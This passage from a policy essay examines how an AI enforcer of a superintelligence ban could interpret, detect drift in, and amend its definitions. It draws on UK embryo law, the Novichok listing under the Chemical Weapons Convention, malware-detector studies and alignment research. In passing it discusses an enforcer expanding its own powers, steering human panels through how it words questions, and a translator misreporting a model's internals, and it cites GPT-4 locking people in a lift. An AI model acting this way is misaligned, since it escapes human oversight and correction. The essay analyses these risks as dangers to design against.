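An enforcer that read its ban by purpose could close gaps without waiting for anyone. But an interpreter who can look past the words can also expand its own powers. In 2002 Quintavalle accused the Court of Appeal of this, saying it had "usurped the functions of Parliament". Reading by purpose has since become normal. Burrows (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, cites Quintavalle's case as authority for interpreting words in light of their context and purpose. His colleague Sales (2025) accepts the central role of purpose but says the reasons for it remain under-theorised.

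Courts can send people to prison by reading a law this way. In 2005 the House of Lords held that a ban on membership of the IRA also covered the Real IRA, a breakaway group that the official list did not name. An AI enforcer could plausibly use the same reasoning to extend a list of forbidden machines to the people who write software for auditing the enforcer.

Defenders reply that purposive reading has limits. In *Jones v Wrotham Park Settled Estates*, a property case, Lord Diplock said that a judge who reads by purpose is still interpreting the text. Before adding words, he said, the judge must know exactly what the law was meant to achieve, see that Parliament overlooked the point by accident, and be able to say with certainty what Parliament would have written. Embryo models would fail the last condition, since nobody knows which rules Parliament would choose for them. Judges do refuse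 to extend a law's wording. In 2015 the High Court declined to treat Uber's smartphone app as a taximeter, although the app calculates fares much as a meter does.

These limits are credible in Britain partly because judges gain little by ignoring them. When the Lords extended the 1990 Act, the HFEA gained the power to license cloning. Parliament could have taken that power away, but it confirmed the extension in 2008. An enforcer that decided for itself whether its ban covered a new machine would have the roles of both the court and the HFEA, so every broad reading would add to its own power.

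Reading the definition literally is not neutral either, because it gives power to whoever finds the gap first. A safer arrangement would let the enforcer propose extending the definition and leave the decision to people who gain no power from it. Those people would need to understand the new machine, though, and the British judges understood cloning only roughly. Pattinson and Kind point out that the courts said that Dolly's makers had transferred a nucleus into the egg, when they had fused the egg with a whole cell.

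## The chemical weapons ban and the Novichok agents

The British embryo law ran into trouble because it defined an embryo by the usual way of making one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which states began signing in 1993, avoids that mistake. The treaty text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The definition covers all such chemicals, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production".

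The treaty took effect in 1997 and now has 193 members. Soviet scientists invented the Novichoks, a class of nerve agents. The treaty has always banned their use as weapons, but the lists that guide its inspectors left most of them out until 2020.

### A rule about purposes and a list for inspectors

Under the treaty's general purpose criterion, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that fit that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful uses (such as industry, farming, research and medicine), protection against chemical weapons, military uses that don't depend on toxicity, and law enforcement. Chlorine is therefore legal for cleaning drinking water but is a chemical weapon if somebody drops it on a town.

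Inspectors cannot observe intentions, so the treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that Schedule 1 contains chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients of weapons. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that also have considerable peaceful uses. States must declare certain work with listed chemicals and admit inspectors, and the rules are strictest for Schedule 1. Laboratories that make less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine are exempt.

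The schedules are a proxy. According to the treaty, they exist for verification, so leaving a chemical off them does not make it legal. The general purpose criterion acts as the purpose layer, though strictly it is a category defined by the purpose of whoever holds the chemical, not the purpose of the people who wrote the ban. This difference would matter for AI, even if it hardly matters for nerve agents.

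### Forbidden but not listed

According to Costanzi and Koblentz, Western governments knew about the Novichoks by the 1990s but did not try to add them to the treaty's lists, because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and revealing a new class of nerve agent to the world. This silence did less harm because an unlisted Novichok weapon was still illegal under the general purpose criterion. If the treaty had banned only listed chemicals, negotiators would have had to choose between revealing the Novichoks and leaving them legal. The drafters of an AI ban could face a similar choice if they knew of an unusually cheap way to build a dangerous system.

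The omission made the inspectors' work harder. A state with Novichok weapons was still breaking the treaty, but a laboratory that handled an unlisted Novichok did not have to report it as a Schedule 1 chemical or expect the inspections that follow. If inspectors had found any, they would have had to work out what it was for, whereas an undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 chemical above the permitted amount is a violation whatever its owner intends.

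The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board considered the Novichoks in 2011 (Kelle, 2022), but the convention's lists of chemicals stayed as they were. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW until 2019, says in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that published descriptions of the agents disagreed and that nobody could verify any of them.

### From Salisbury to the new lists

In March 2018 somebody used a Novichok to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent living in Salisbury, England, and his daughter. Both survived. That June, in nearby Amesbury, Dawn Sturgess sprayed her wrists from a discarded perfume bottle that contained a Novichok, and died. Britain accused Russia, which denied involvement. The dispute was about who was responsible, and no court or conference had to decide whether the treaty covered the poison.

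Adding the poison to the lists took longer. *Article XV* of the treaty makes its main text very hard to amend. A majority of all members must vote in favour with none against, and every state that voted in favour must then ratify the amendment. Changing the lists is easier:

1. A state sends a proposal to the OPCW's Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The Executive Council, a smaller governing body, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
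3. Members have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation stands.
4. If any state objects, the full conference of members decides at its next session.
5. An approved change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, and no state has to ratify it.

Even without objections, a change can therefore take about a year. Guatemala raised the possibility of an amendment within a month of the Salisbury attack, and Russia soon urged the OPCW's staff to draft one. But only a member state can start the procedure. Kelle says these delegations did not fully appreciate this, and no state made a formal proposal until October.

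That proposal came from Canada, the Netherlands and the United States, and would have added two broad families of Novichoks to Schedule 1. Russia proposed five groups of its own in November. Two were small subsets of the same families. The others were one more Novichok, some unrelated agents that the United States had studied during the Cold War, and a group that the OPCW's staff judged unsuitable for Schedule 1.

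Critics of the joint proposal, including Russia, thought it could be both too broad and too narrow. Kelle calculated that its general descriptions covered about 300 billion possible chemicals, some of which might not be very toxic. The two chemical families it covered also might not include every dangerous agent.

The council backed the joint proposal in January 2019 and rejected the Russian one in February. In April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the full conference. Russia then dropped the unsuitable group of chemicals from its proposal. On 27 November the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus, according to the CWC Coalition's daily reports, *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW, 2020) and were the first in the treaty's history.

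| Event | Date | Time until the new lists took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet scientists begin developing Novichoks | 1970s | More than 40 years |
| Published discussion that Kelle cites | 1995 | About 25 years |
| A former Soviet chemist describes them in a book | 2009 | About 11 years |
| The OPCW's advisory board considers them | 2011 | About 9 years |
| Salisbury poisoning | March 2018 | 27 months |
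| First formal proposal | October 2018 | About 20 months |
| Conference adopts the changes | November 2019 | 6 months |

The delay is striking because hardly anyone had a reason to oppose listing these chemicals. The advisory board reportedly found no peaceful use for them. Australia's regulator, ASNO, reports in *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997* that nobody in the country had ever been interested in making them, so the change cost its economy nothing. A new limit on AI would probably restrict work that many people value, and they would oppose it.

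The delay also gave states time to dismantle facilities that they would otherwise have had to declare when the change took effect. In April 2018 Russia announced that it would demolish the research centre where, according to former Soviet scientists, the Novichoks originated. Costanzi and Koblentz point out that if it did so by June 2020, it would never have to declare the site under the new rules.

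Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that the new lists left gaps. That August, little more than two months after the changes took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on the lists. Kelle concludes that no list, however long or sophisticated, will ever be complete.

Listing the Novichok agents earlier would probably not have prevented either attack, since a state that makes poison for secret assassinations is unlikely to declare it. But it would have given laboratories a reason to prepare for these agents and made possession easier to punish without proof of intent.

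### A dispute about the purpose itself

No state argued that Novichoks had a legitimate use. But states disagreed about chemicals that act on the central nervous system, such as the painkiller fentanyl, because police could spray them to make people unconscious.

In October 2002 an armed group held hostages in a Moscow theatre, and Russian special forces ended the siege with an aerosol of such chemicals. The forces freed hostages, but the chemicals killed 125 people, according to the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW*.

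The treaty permits toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", but does not define law enforcement. A government could read this as allowing police to use any toxic chemical in suitable amounts, or only mild irritants such as tear gas. The CWC Coalition says that the treaty's ambiguous terms, including this key one, were compromises that negotiators needed to reach agreement. Unlike Hart's legislators, who had no aim regarding toy cars because they had not thought of them, the treaty's negotiators left their aim unclear because they could not agree on one.

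The advisory board thought in 2003 that chemists were unlikely to find a chemical acting on the central nervous system that was safe enough. An aerosol spreads unevenly, people react differently to the same dose, and the chemical has to work fast. On 1 December 2021 the conference decided that spraying these chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes". It based the decision, OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), on the current state of science and asked the board to keep reviewing it. Eighty-five states voted for the decision, 10, including Russia and China, voted against it, and 33 abstained.

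Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision contradicted the treaty and did not name the chemicals it covered. He told the Russian news agency TASS that there are about 10,000 such substances, with uses in farming and medicine. His complaint about breadth is fair, but the decision covers only spraying these chemicals for law enforcement, not their use in farming or medicine. The US government's *Condition 10(C) Report* says the effort was partly a response to concerns that Russia and Iran were developing such chemicals for offensive purposes.

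With ten states opposed, a formal amendment to the treaty would have failed. The conference instead interpreted the existing words, much as British judges did with the embryo law. Russia complained, as Bruno Quintavalle had, that this went beyond the text. The vote established the conference's position but did not persuade the minority.

### What has changed in 2025 and 2026

Recent disputes have been more about proof and which treaty applies than about additions to the lists. In February 2026 five European governments announced that Navalny, who died in a Russian prison in 2024, had very probably been killed with epibatidine, a poison found in South American frogs. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) says they reported this to the OPCW as a Russian breach of the chemical weapons treaty. Russia's representative answered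 that only the biological weapons treaty covers toxins, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. That is hard to reconcile with the chemical weapons treaty's definition, which covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin.

Members can demand an inspection of a suspected site, but none has ever done so. A former OPCW official told Meduza that an inspection would probably find little in this case, because an ordinary laboratory could have made the poison and then removed the traces. The means of checking also lagged behind the treaty's existing ban on toxin weapons. In October 2026 Britain backed a draft decision to set up a network of laboratories for identifying biological toxins, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

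In July, the European Union sanctioned six Russians involved in developing chemical weapons, including epibatidine. In October, it extended the legal framework for such sanctions to 2031, according to The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031* (2026). Russia lost its seat on the OPCW's Executive Council in 2023 and failed to regain it in 2024 and 2025.

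In November 2026 a Ukrainian government report concluded that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield. Police may lawfully use these chemicals against rioters, so a list of forbidden substances could not express the ban on using them in war. The *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from Britain's Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, called for the OPCW to identify those responsible and warned that AI could change the nature of the chemical threat and how common it is.

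### Stockpiles, minds and a single judge

Neither the Novichoks nor the frog poison required anyone to rewrite the definition of a chemical weapon. That is a strong argument for giving an enforcer a broad rule with separate lists that are easy to change. A similar rule for AI might forbid any dangerous system unless its owner intended it for a permitted purpose and its type and scale suited that purpose.

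This would be much harder to apply to AI. Scientists can measure how toxic a chemical is, but nobody can reliably predict before training what an AI will be able to do. The size of a stockpile also helps inspectors judge its purpose, because no medical use requires ten tonnes of nerve agent. The purpose of an AI research programme is harder to judge. The people who redirected a drug-discovery model towards poisons did so within hours, and an inspector could not have learned their purpose from the size of the model.

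The general purpose criterion also suits superintelligence poorly because it depends on intentions. The drafters at MIRI fear that a superintelligence could kill everyone even if its makers meant well, but a rule based on intentions would permit a sincere developer to build one for medical research. Unlike a nerve agent, an advanced AI might have aims of its own that its makers neither chose nor know about. The ban would have to depend on what the system could do, as the draft agreement's definition of superintelligence does, so inspectors would again have to predict its capabilities.

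The treaty also benefits from having many states decide what it covers. Russia's proposal added agents that the Western one had left out, and the Western proposal covered far more Novichoks, so the final lists were more complete than either draft. The votes on nervous-system chemicals publicly recorded that states disputed the meaning of "law enforcement". An enforcer with a single judgement might settle such a question internally, and outsiders would not know there had been any doubt.

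Open disagreement allowed Russia, a state under suspicion, to delay the rules for checking on it. If Russia had not objected in April 2019, the joint proposal could have taken effect that October, about eight months earlier than it did. An enforcer that answered to nobody would avoid such delays, but it would also have to interpret its own exemption from the ban. Under the chemical treaty, 128 states voted or abstained on how far the exception for law enforcement went, and Russia, whose forces had used the chemicals in Moscow, had only one vote.

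## How an enforcer could notice and repair an outdated definition

States added the Novichoks to the chemical weapons lists after a poisoning showed that the lists omitted them. If an enforcer waits for a superintelligence to expose a gap in its definition, there may be nobody left to amend it, so the enforcer has to notice the gap before any harm occurs. Somebody then has to close the gap without letting the enforcer forbid whatever it likes.

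### Drift in the inputs and drift in the answers

An enforcer that sorts projects into forbidden and permitted ones is a classifier. It observes some features of each project, x, such as its chips, power use and FLOP count, and assigns a label, y. The probability of meeting a project with certain features and a certain correct label is

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how common the features x are, and P(y | x) is the probability that a project with those features deserves the label y. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x) over time. If only P(x) changes, the correct label for each kind of project stays the same, but the enforcer may meet more of the kinds it judges badly.

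Suppose universities double their number of training runs at 10²¹ FLOP. The enforcer sees more of these runs, but each is as safe as before, so only P(x) has changed. Then somebody invents an algorithm that makes a run of that size dangerous. Now P(y | x) has changed, though every feature the enforcer records looks the same as before.

An enforcer can detect a change in P(x) on its own by comparing this year's projects with last year's. To detect concept drift, a change in P(y | x), it needs new labels, so somebody has to find out which new runs produced something dangerous. P(y | x) can also change without any new technology, for instance if people come to believe that emulated humans have a right to exist.

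### How malware detectors aged

Detectors of malicious software, or malware, have had this problem for years. They have to classify apps written after the detectors were built, including some designed to evade them.

In *TESSERACT* (2024), Kan, McFadden and colleagues tested two malware detectors on 259,230 Android apps from 2014 to 2018, about 10% of them malicious. Drebin, a simple statistical classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network, both use features such as the permissions an app requests. The researchers trained both detectors on the 2014 apps, then tested them month by month on apps from the next four years without updating them.

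They scored the detectors with F1, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and has a maximum of 1. When the researchers shuffled all five years together, so that the detectors could train on apps newer than those they were tested on, Drebin scored 0.85 and DeepDrebin 0.84. In time order, they averaged only 0.50 and 0.49. Most of the errors were missed malware. Over the four years, Drebin let through 13,251 malicious apps and raised 3,201 false alarms.

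Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, found the same imbalance over a longer period. They trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on apps from as late as 2025. The detector that initially did best missed 1.7% of the malware from its own period, 51% from 2016 and 2017, and an average of 64% from 2018 onwards. Meanwhile, its false alarms fell from 2.7% to 1.3% of harmless apps. Its ability to detect malware declined unevenly, partly recovering from 2019 to 2022 and dropping sharply again in 2024.

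An enforcer whose definition went out of date in this way would seem to improve. It would trouble fewer innocent people each year, so it would receive fewer complaints, and its records would not show the dangerous projects it missed.

No one knows how fast this would happen to an enforcer. Kan and colleagues saw less decline in a detector for Windows programs and almost none in one for PDF files, though they tested the PDF detector for only ten weeks. Both teams use "concept drift" for any change in the data, so their results don't separate changes in P(y | x) from changes in P(x).

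### What retraining and abstaining recovered

Kan and colleagues then tried several ways to slow the decline:

| Monthly treatment | Apps that needed a new label, over four years | Drebin's average F1 | DeepDrebin's average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Label the 1% of apps the detector is least sure of, and retrain | 1,993 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| The same with 25% of apps | 50,355 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
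| Label every app and retrain | 201,490 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Set doubtful apps aside, without retraining | 0 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 42 a month, achieved nearly half the improvement of labelling them all. The researchers cite an estimate that an average company can label about 80 apps a day by hand, so labelling 42 would take about half a day each month. Labelling all four years of apps would take almost seven years. Molina-Coronado, Mori and colleagues found in *Efficient Concept Drift Handling for Batch Android Malware Detection Models* (2023) that engineers can also save effort by retraining only when a test detects drift.

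Setting doubtful cases aside helped much less. It also quarantined 15% of the apps with Drebin and 17% with DeepDrebin, and somebody would have to check those by hand.

The enforcer relies on its detector's uncertainty to choose which cases to have labeled and which to set aside. If the detector classified a rack of living neurons as medical equipment with high confidence, the enforcer would neither abstain nor ask anyone to label it.

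A newer approach relies less on old examples. *Moirae* (2026) describes a group of AI agents that examine what an app does when it runs, without training on labelled apps. Their accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92% on apps from 2017 to 2021, while an older detector's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. The agents still missed about 23% of the malware from 2021. The comparison may also overstate their advantage, because the models behind them could have learned about that malware from later texts.

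Labels would be much harder to get for AI than for malware. Both malware studies counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus products had flagged it. No comparable set of detectors exists for superintelligence, and there might never be more than one confirmed example.

### Disagreement as a warning

An enforcer built on language models could read a written definition instead of learning from labelled cases. Models often interpret the same rule differently, and the enforcer could use their disagreement as a sign that the rule has become unclear.

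*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. Five smaller open models judged whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%.

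The researchers measured disagreement by entropy, −Σ p log p, where p is the share of models giving each answer. In bits, entropy is 0 when all five models agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two. Telling the models how to read a rule, for instance by its wording or its purpose, usually lowered the entropy. Lower entropy makes an enforcer more predictable but not necessarily more accurate, since all five models can agree on a wrong answer.

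Without such instructions, the models tended to read rules broadly. This tendency was strongest for a few rules, including one to "minimize existential risks for humanity", which is close to the rule an enforcer would have. He and colleagues also describe a conversation in which GPT-4 played a lift operator bound by Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. When told of a deadly epidemic outside, it locked a couple in the lift to keep them safe.

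*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) found that even three leading models agreed only moderately on whether responses followed a published specification. It also found that disagreement can help reveal problems in a specification. When five OpenAI models responded very differently to a request, they were 5 to 13 times as likely to break the company's specification frequently, often because two of the specification's principles conflicted.

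Models are also imperfect guides to what people mean. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) finds that models' answers to questions of legal interpretation correlate at best moderately with people's. American judges have nevertheless begun to consult them. Kevin Newsom, for example, asked ChatGPT what "landscaping" means. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses the risk that a model will choose one meaning of an ambiguous word without anyone noticing the ambiguity.

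An enforcer could reduce that risk by consulting several models from different makers and referring split decisions to people. But the models would have learned from much the same texts. If they all classified minds as either born or programmed, they might all make the same mistake about a dish of neurons, and the case would not be referred to people.

### Asking people

Suppose the models do disagree about the emulation of the woman who donated her brain, when it runs as a single copy at normal speed. The simplest repair is for the enforcer to describe the case to a panel of people and follow their answer.

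The panel could consider whether to forbid people like her, a question the drafters never considered. In Hart's terms, the panel could supply the missing aim. It could do so within days, and its answer would become a label for the next case.

But people's concepts also drift, and the enforcer could end up consulting opinions that it had helped to form. A panel in 2050 might include people who had known her. If the enforcer had deleted every emulation for a century, the members of a panel in 2150 might never have met one and might think of emulations only as contraband.

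It could influence the panel more directly through how it worded the question. "May we delete a mother of two?" and "May we delete an unlicensed system that performs 10¹⁹ operations a second and can copy itself?" could refer to the same file, so an enforcer could get the answer it expected without lying.

It would help if the woman and her opponents each wrote a briefing, and if she could speak to the panel herself. Organisers could also include a few old cases every year, with the descriptions unchanged. If a new panel decided those cases differently, the cause would probably be a change in people's standards rather than in the technology. The organisers would still have to decide whether that change was moral progress or the effect of living under the enforcer.

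### Amendment by a council

Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on institutions that can act at different speeds. The head of the technical staff can immediately change the training limits, the chip limit and the boundary of restricted research if waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless a council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and either can veto any staff proposal. Amending the main text, which presumably includes the definition of AI, requires a consensus of the council. Other countries can only recommend amendments, though they can attend a review conference every three years.

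The drafters chose consensus partly to protect the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. They point out that states have never amended the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, and have instead adapted it through conferences every five years. States have not formally amended the Outer Space Treaty either, but have negotiated new treaties when new problems arose. These examples suggest that a rigid text can last for decades, but also that an error in its basic definitions might remain in place for as long.

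The main objection is that a veto protects whoever benefits from a gap in the definition. If China led the world in brain emulation, it could let an emergency restriction on connectomics lapse after thirty days. The draft's article on emergency changes also doesn't say whether the head of the staff could reissue the same change on day 31, which could make a temporary power permanent without a vote.

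The draft offers the emulated woman a quicker remedy than an amendment. The technical staff can exempt activities that their head considers safe, even above the training limits. Her everyday learning could count as a prohibited training run after 28 hours, but with an exemption she could go on living and learning under supervision. Either council member could veto the exemption, however, perhaps for reasons unrelated to her, such as a trade dispute.

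### Concept extrapolation

Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who co-founded the company Aligned AI, wants machines to do more of this work themselves. He uses the term "concept extrapolation" for extending a concept to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. The machine first finds several versions of the concept that all fit its past examples. It then checks where those versions disagree on new, unlabelled examples, and either acts cautiously or asks a person which version they meant.

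Armstrong's group built a test from pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every happy face had the word "HAPPY" written on it and every sad face had "SAD", so a classifier could learn to read the words and ignore the faces. The unlabelled pictures included happy faces with "SAD" on them and sad faces with "HAPPY". The group wanted to produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words, so that somebody could choose between them.

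The group also used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs through obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the right end of the level, and ordinary agents tend to learn to run right. When the designers move the coin, these agents often run past it. In 2023 Armstrong and colleagues reported an agent that learned to pursue the coin in the new levels without any new information about rewards.

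An enforcer's past examples of AI would all have run on chips and come out of training, and none would have remembered a childhood. The emulated woman also runs on chips, but she remembers a childhood and did not come out of training. The enforcer could therefore work out that "AI" might mean anything intelligent that runs on chips, or only something that people have trained, and ask which was meant. This would be a real improvement on silently choosing one meaning.

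The experiments involved only two plausible meanings, but a definition of AI has many more. If ten features have always appeared together in AI and never anywhere else, then 1,023 combinations of them fit the past equally well. The enforcer also has to think of the relevant features. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem. If the enforcer forbids whatever any version of the definition forbids, it will delete the woman. If it forbids only what every version forbids, a dangerous machine could escape the ban because it lacks one unimportant feature.

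### Finding the old concept in a new model

Armstrong's method deals with a concept that has several possible extensions. An enforcer that has replaced its ontology first has to find the concept in the new one. This is the problem of ontology identification, which the diamond-making AI faces when it learns that atoms have nuclei. De Blanc's method addresses this problem only for very small worlds.

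One approach is to describe the role that carbon atoms played in the old model, then look for whatever plays that role in the new one. The description might say that carbon atoms come in units, form up to four bonds and stay intact when a diamond melts. In the new model, nuclei with six protons and their electrons would fit. The designers have to make the description specific enough to fit only one thing, but not so specific that nothing fits.

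Another approach is to train a translator that answers questions about the AI's model in human terms. People would ask it about thousands of stones they could test themselves, reward correct answers, and then rely on it for stones they couldn't test. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center, a research group in Berkeley, described the main danger of this approach. The translator might learn to predict what people would conclude instead of reporting what the AI's model contains. Both strategies give the same answers during training. People would most need the translator when a fake is good enough to pass every human test, and in that case the two strategies would give different answers.

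Even a perfect translation of the definition into an enforcer's new ontology might not decide the woman's case. Suppose a future enforcer no longer divides the world into programs and organisms, and thinks only of patterns that process information. It might correctly find that the woman who died and the emulation are the same kind of pattern. But the drafters forbade one kind of thing and protected the other, so this finding would not tell the enforcer how to treat her. Similarly, knowing that a crystal is made of carbon-14 does not settle whether it counts as a diamond.

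### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask when a translation between ontologies is guaranteed to exist. They consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observable parts of the world but explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. With two parts, X₁ and X₂, a latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation:** once you know Λ, X₁ tells you nothing more about X₂.
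- **Redundancy:** you can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas is a good approximate example. If the gas in a sealed box has settled to an even temperature, you could measure that temperature in either of two small regions far apart. Once you knew it, you could learn almost nothing more about the movements of the atoms in one region by studying those in the other.

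Suppose another agent explains the connection between the two regions with its own latent, M, which also meets the mediation condition. Then Λ must be a function of M. This is because you can calculate Λ from either X₁ or X₂, and the results always match. But once M is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent. Two independent quantities can always match only if neither varies, so M must fix the value of Λ.

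Wentworth and Lorell show that the natural latent conditions are both necessary and sufficient for such a guarantee. They also suggest that if an old theory correctly predicted two parts of the world, and a new theory explains all the interactions between them, then concepts that were natural latents in the old theory can still be translated into the new one. A drafter could therefore make a ban more durable by writing it in terms of natural latents.

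Real concepts meet the conditions only roughly. In that case, the same argument gives a limit on how much uncertainty about Λ remains for someone who knows M:

H(Λ | M) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | M) + H(Λ | X₁) + H(Λ | X₂)

H measures uncertainty, and I measures how much one part still reveals about the other. The first term on the right therefore measures how far M fails to mediate, and the other two measure how far Λ fails to be redundant. If all three are small, the translation is nearly exact on average.

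The theorem limits uncertainty only on average, which is a weakness for an enforcer. Suppose Λ is a yes-or-no answer, and the translation is perfect for ordinary cases, but one case in a million is an emulation, for which the translation is no better than a coin toss. The average uncertainty is then only a millionth of a bit, so the bound could be very small even though the translation was useless for every emulation. The theorem also guarantees only that a translation exists. The agents would still have to find out which of their concepts are natural latents, and of what.

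The woman's character may be close to a natural latent. You could learn it from a month of her conversations in spring or a month in autumn, and it would explain most of what the two months have in common. If so, an enforcer with a very different ontology should still be able to recognise her as the same person. But the enforcer couldn't learn from any number of her conversations whether the drafters would have let her live, because that depends on their values rather than her behaviour.

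### Who should be able to change the definition

All these repairs lead to a dilemma. If the enforcer can revise its definition, it may widen the definition to cover its critics, or a clever developer may persuade it to make an exception. If it can't, the definition will go out of date.

Both risks grow with the length of the enforcer's term. If a revisable definition has a 1% chance each year of a disastrous revision, the chance of at least one over 200 years is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A fixed definition carries the same risk if there is a 1% chance each year that somebody invents a disastrous exception to it. These rates are made up, but they illustrate why a small yearly risk doesn't make either choice safe.

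Goertzel's Nanny, as TerminalAwareness and Dixon-Luinenburg summarise it, is a compromise in which the wording of its goals would stay fixed but people could correct how it interprets them. This could save the emulated woman if someone persuaded the Nanny that she was not what the drafters had feared. But a person who can persuade the Nanny to adopt a good interpretation may also be able to persuade it to adopt a bad one, and nobody can prompt it about a danger that nobody has noticed. Its mistakes would end when it handed over to another AI, though that might take two centuries.

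An expiry date would force people to look at the definition more often. The draft agreement has no expiry date, but it does have reviews every three years. At Ho's rate of progress, a result that took 10²⁴ FLOP at one review would take less than the monitoring limit by the next. The staff could adjust the limits between reviews, but a definition that people examined only every 20 years would obviously go out of date.

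It is harder to decide what should happen if people can't agree on a replacement by the deadline. If the ban lapses, a government that wants to build superintelligence only has to block the talks. If the old definition stays in force, the deadline has no effect. Drafters could make the ban stricter after a missed deadline, which would give developers a reason to negotiate, but it would also give the enforcer a reason to prolong the talks if it wanted more power. A stricter ban might also outlaw the emulated woman overnight, only because diplomats had run out of time.

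As with the embryo law, the safest arrangement is probably to let the enforcer apply the definition and leave changes to a body that gains no power from them. An emergency power like the one in the draft agreement could make this fast enough. The enforcer could stop an unfamiliar project for thirty days and publish its reasons while that body decided whether to extend the ban. Engineers could also keep a public collection of decided cases and check that every new version of the enforcer still decided them the same way.

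The separation could not be perfect, because applying a rule to something new always involves some interpretation. The five models, for example, interpreted identical sentences differently. The deciding body would also depend on the enforcer for much of its information, and it would have to remain competent and independent for longer than most governments have existed. It would need its own inspectors and technical advisers, and probably its own AI from a different maker.

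The body would also need a rule for deadlock. Once the enforcer had paused the emulated woman, she could neither do harm nor complain, so the body would have no urgent reason to decide her case. A thirty-day pause could then last a hundred years. To prevent that, the drafters would have to limit how long the enforcer could keep a person paused, and decide in advance whether to restart her when the time ran out.
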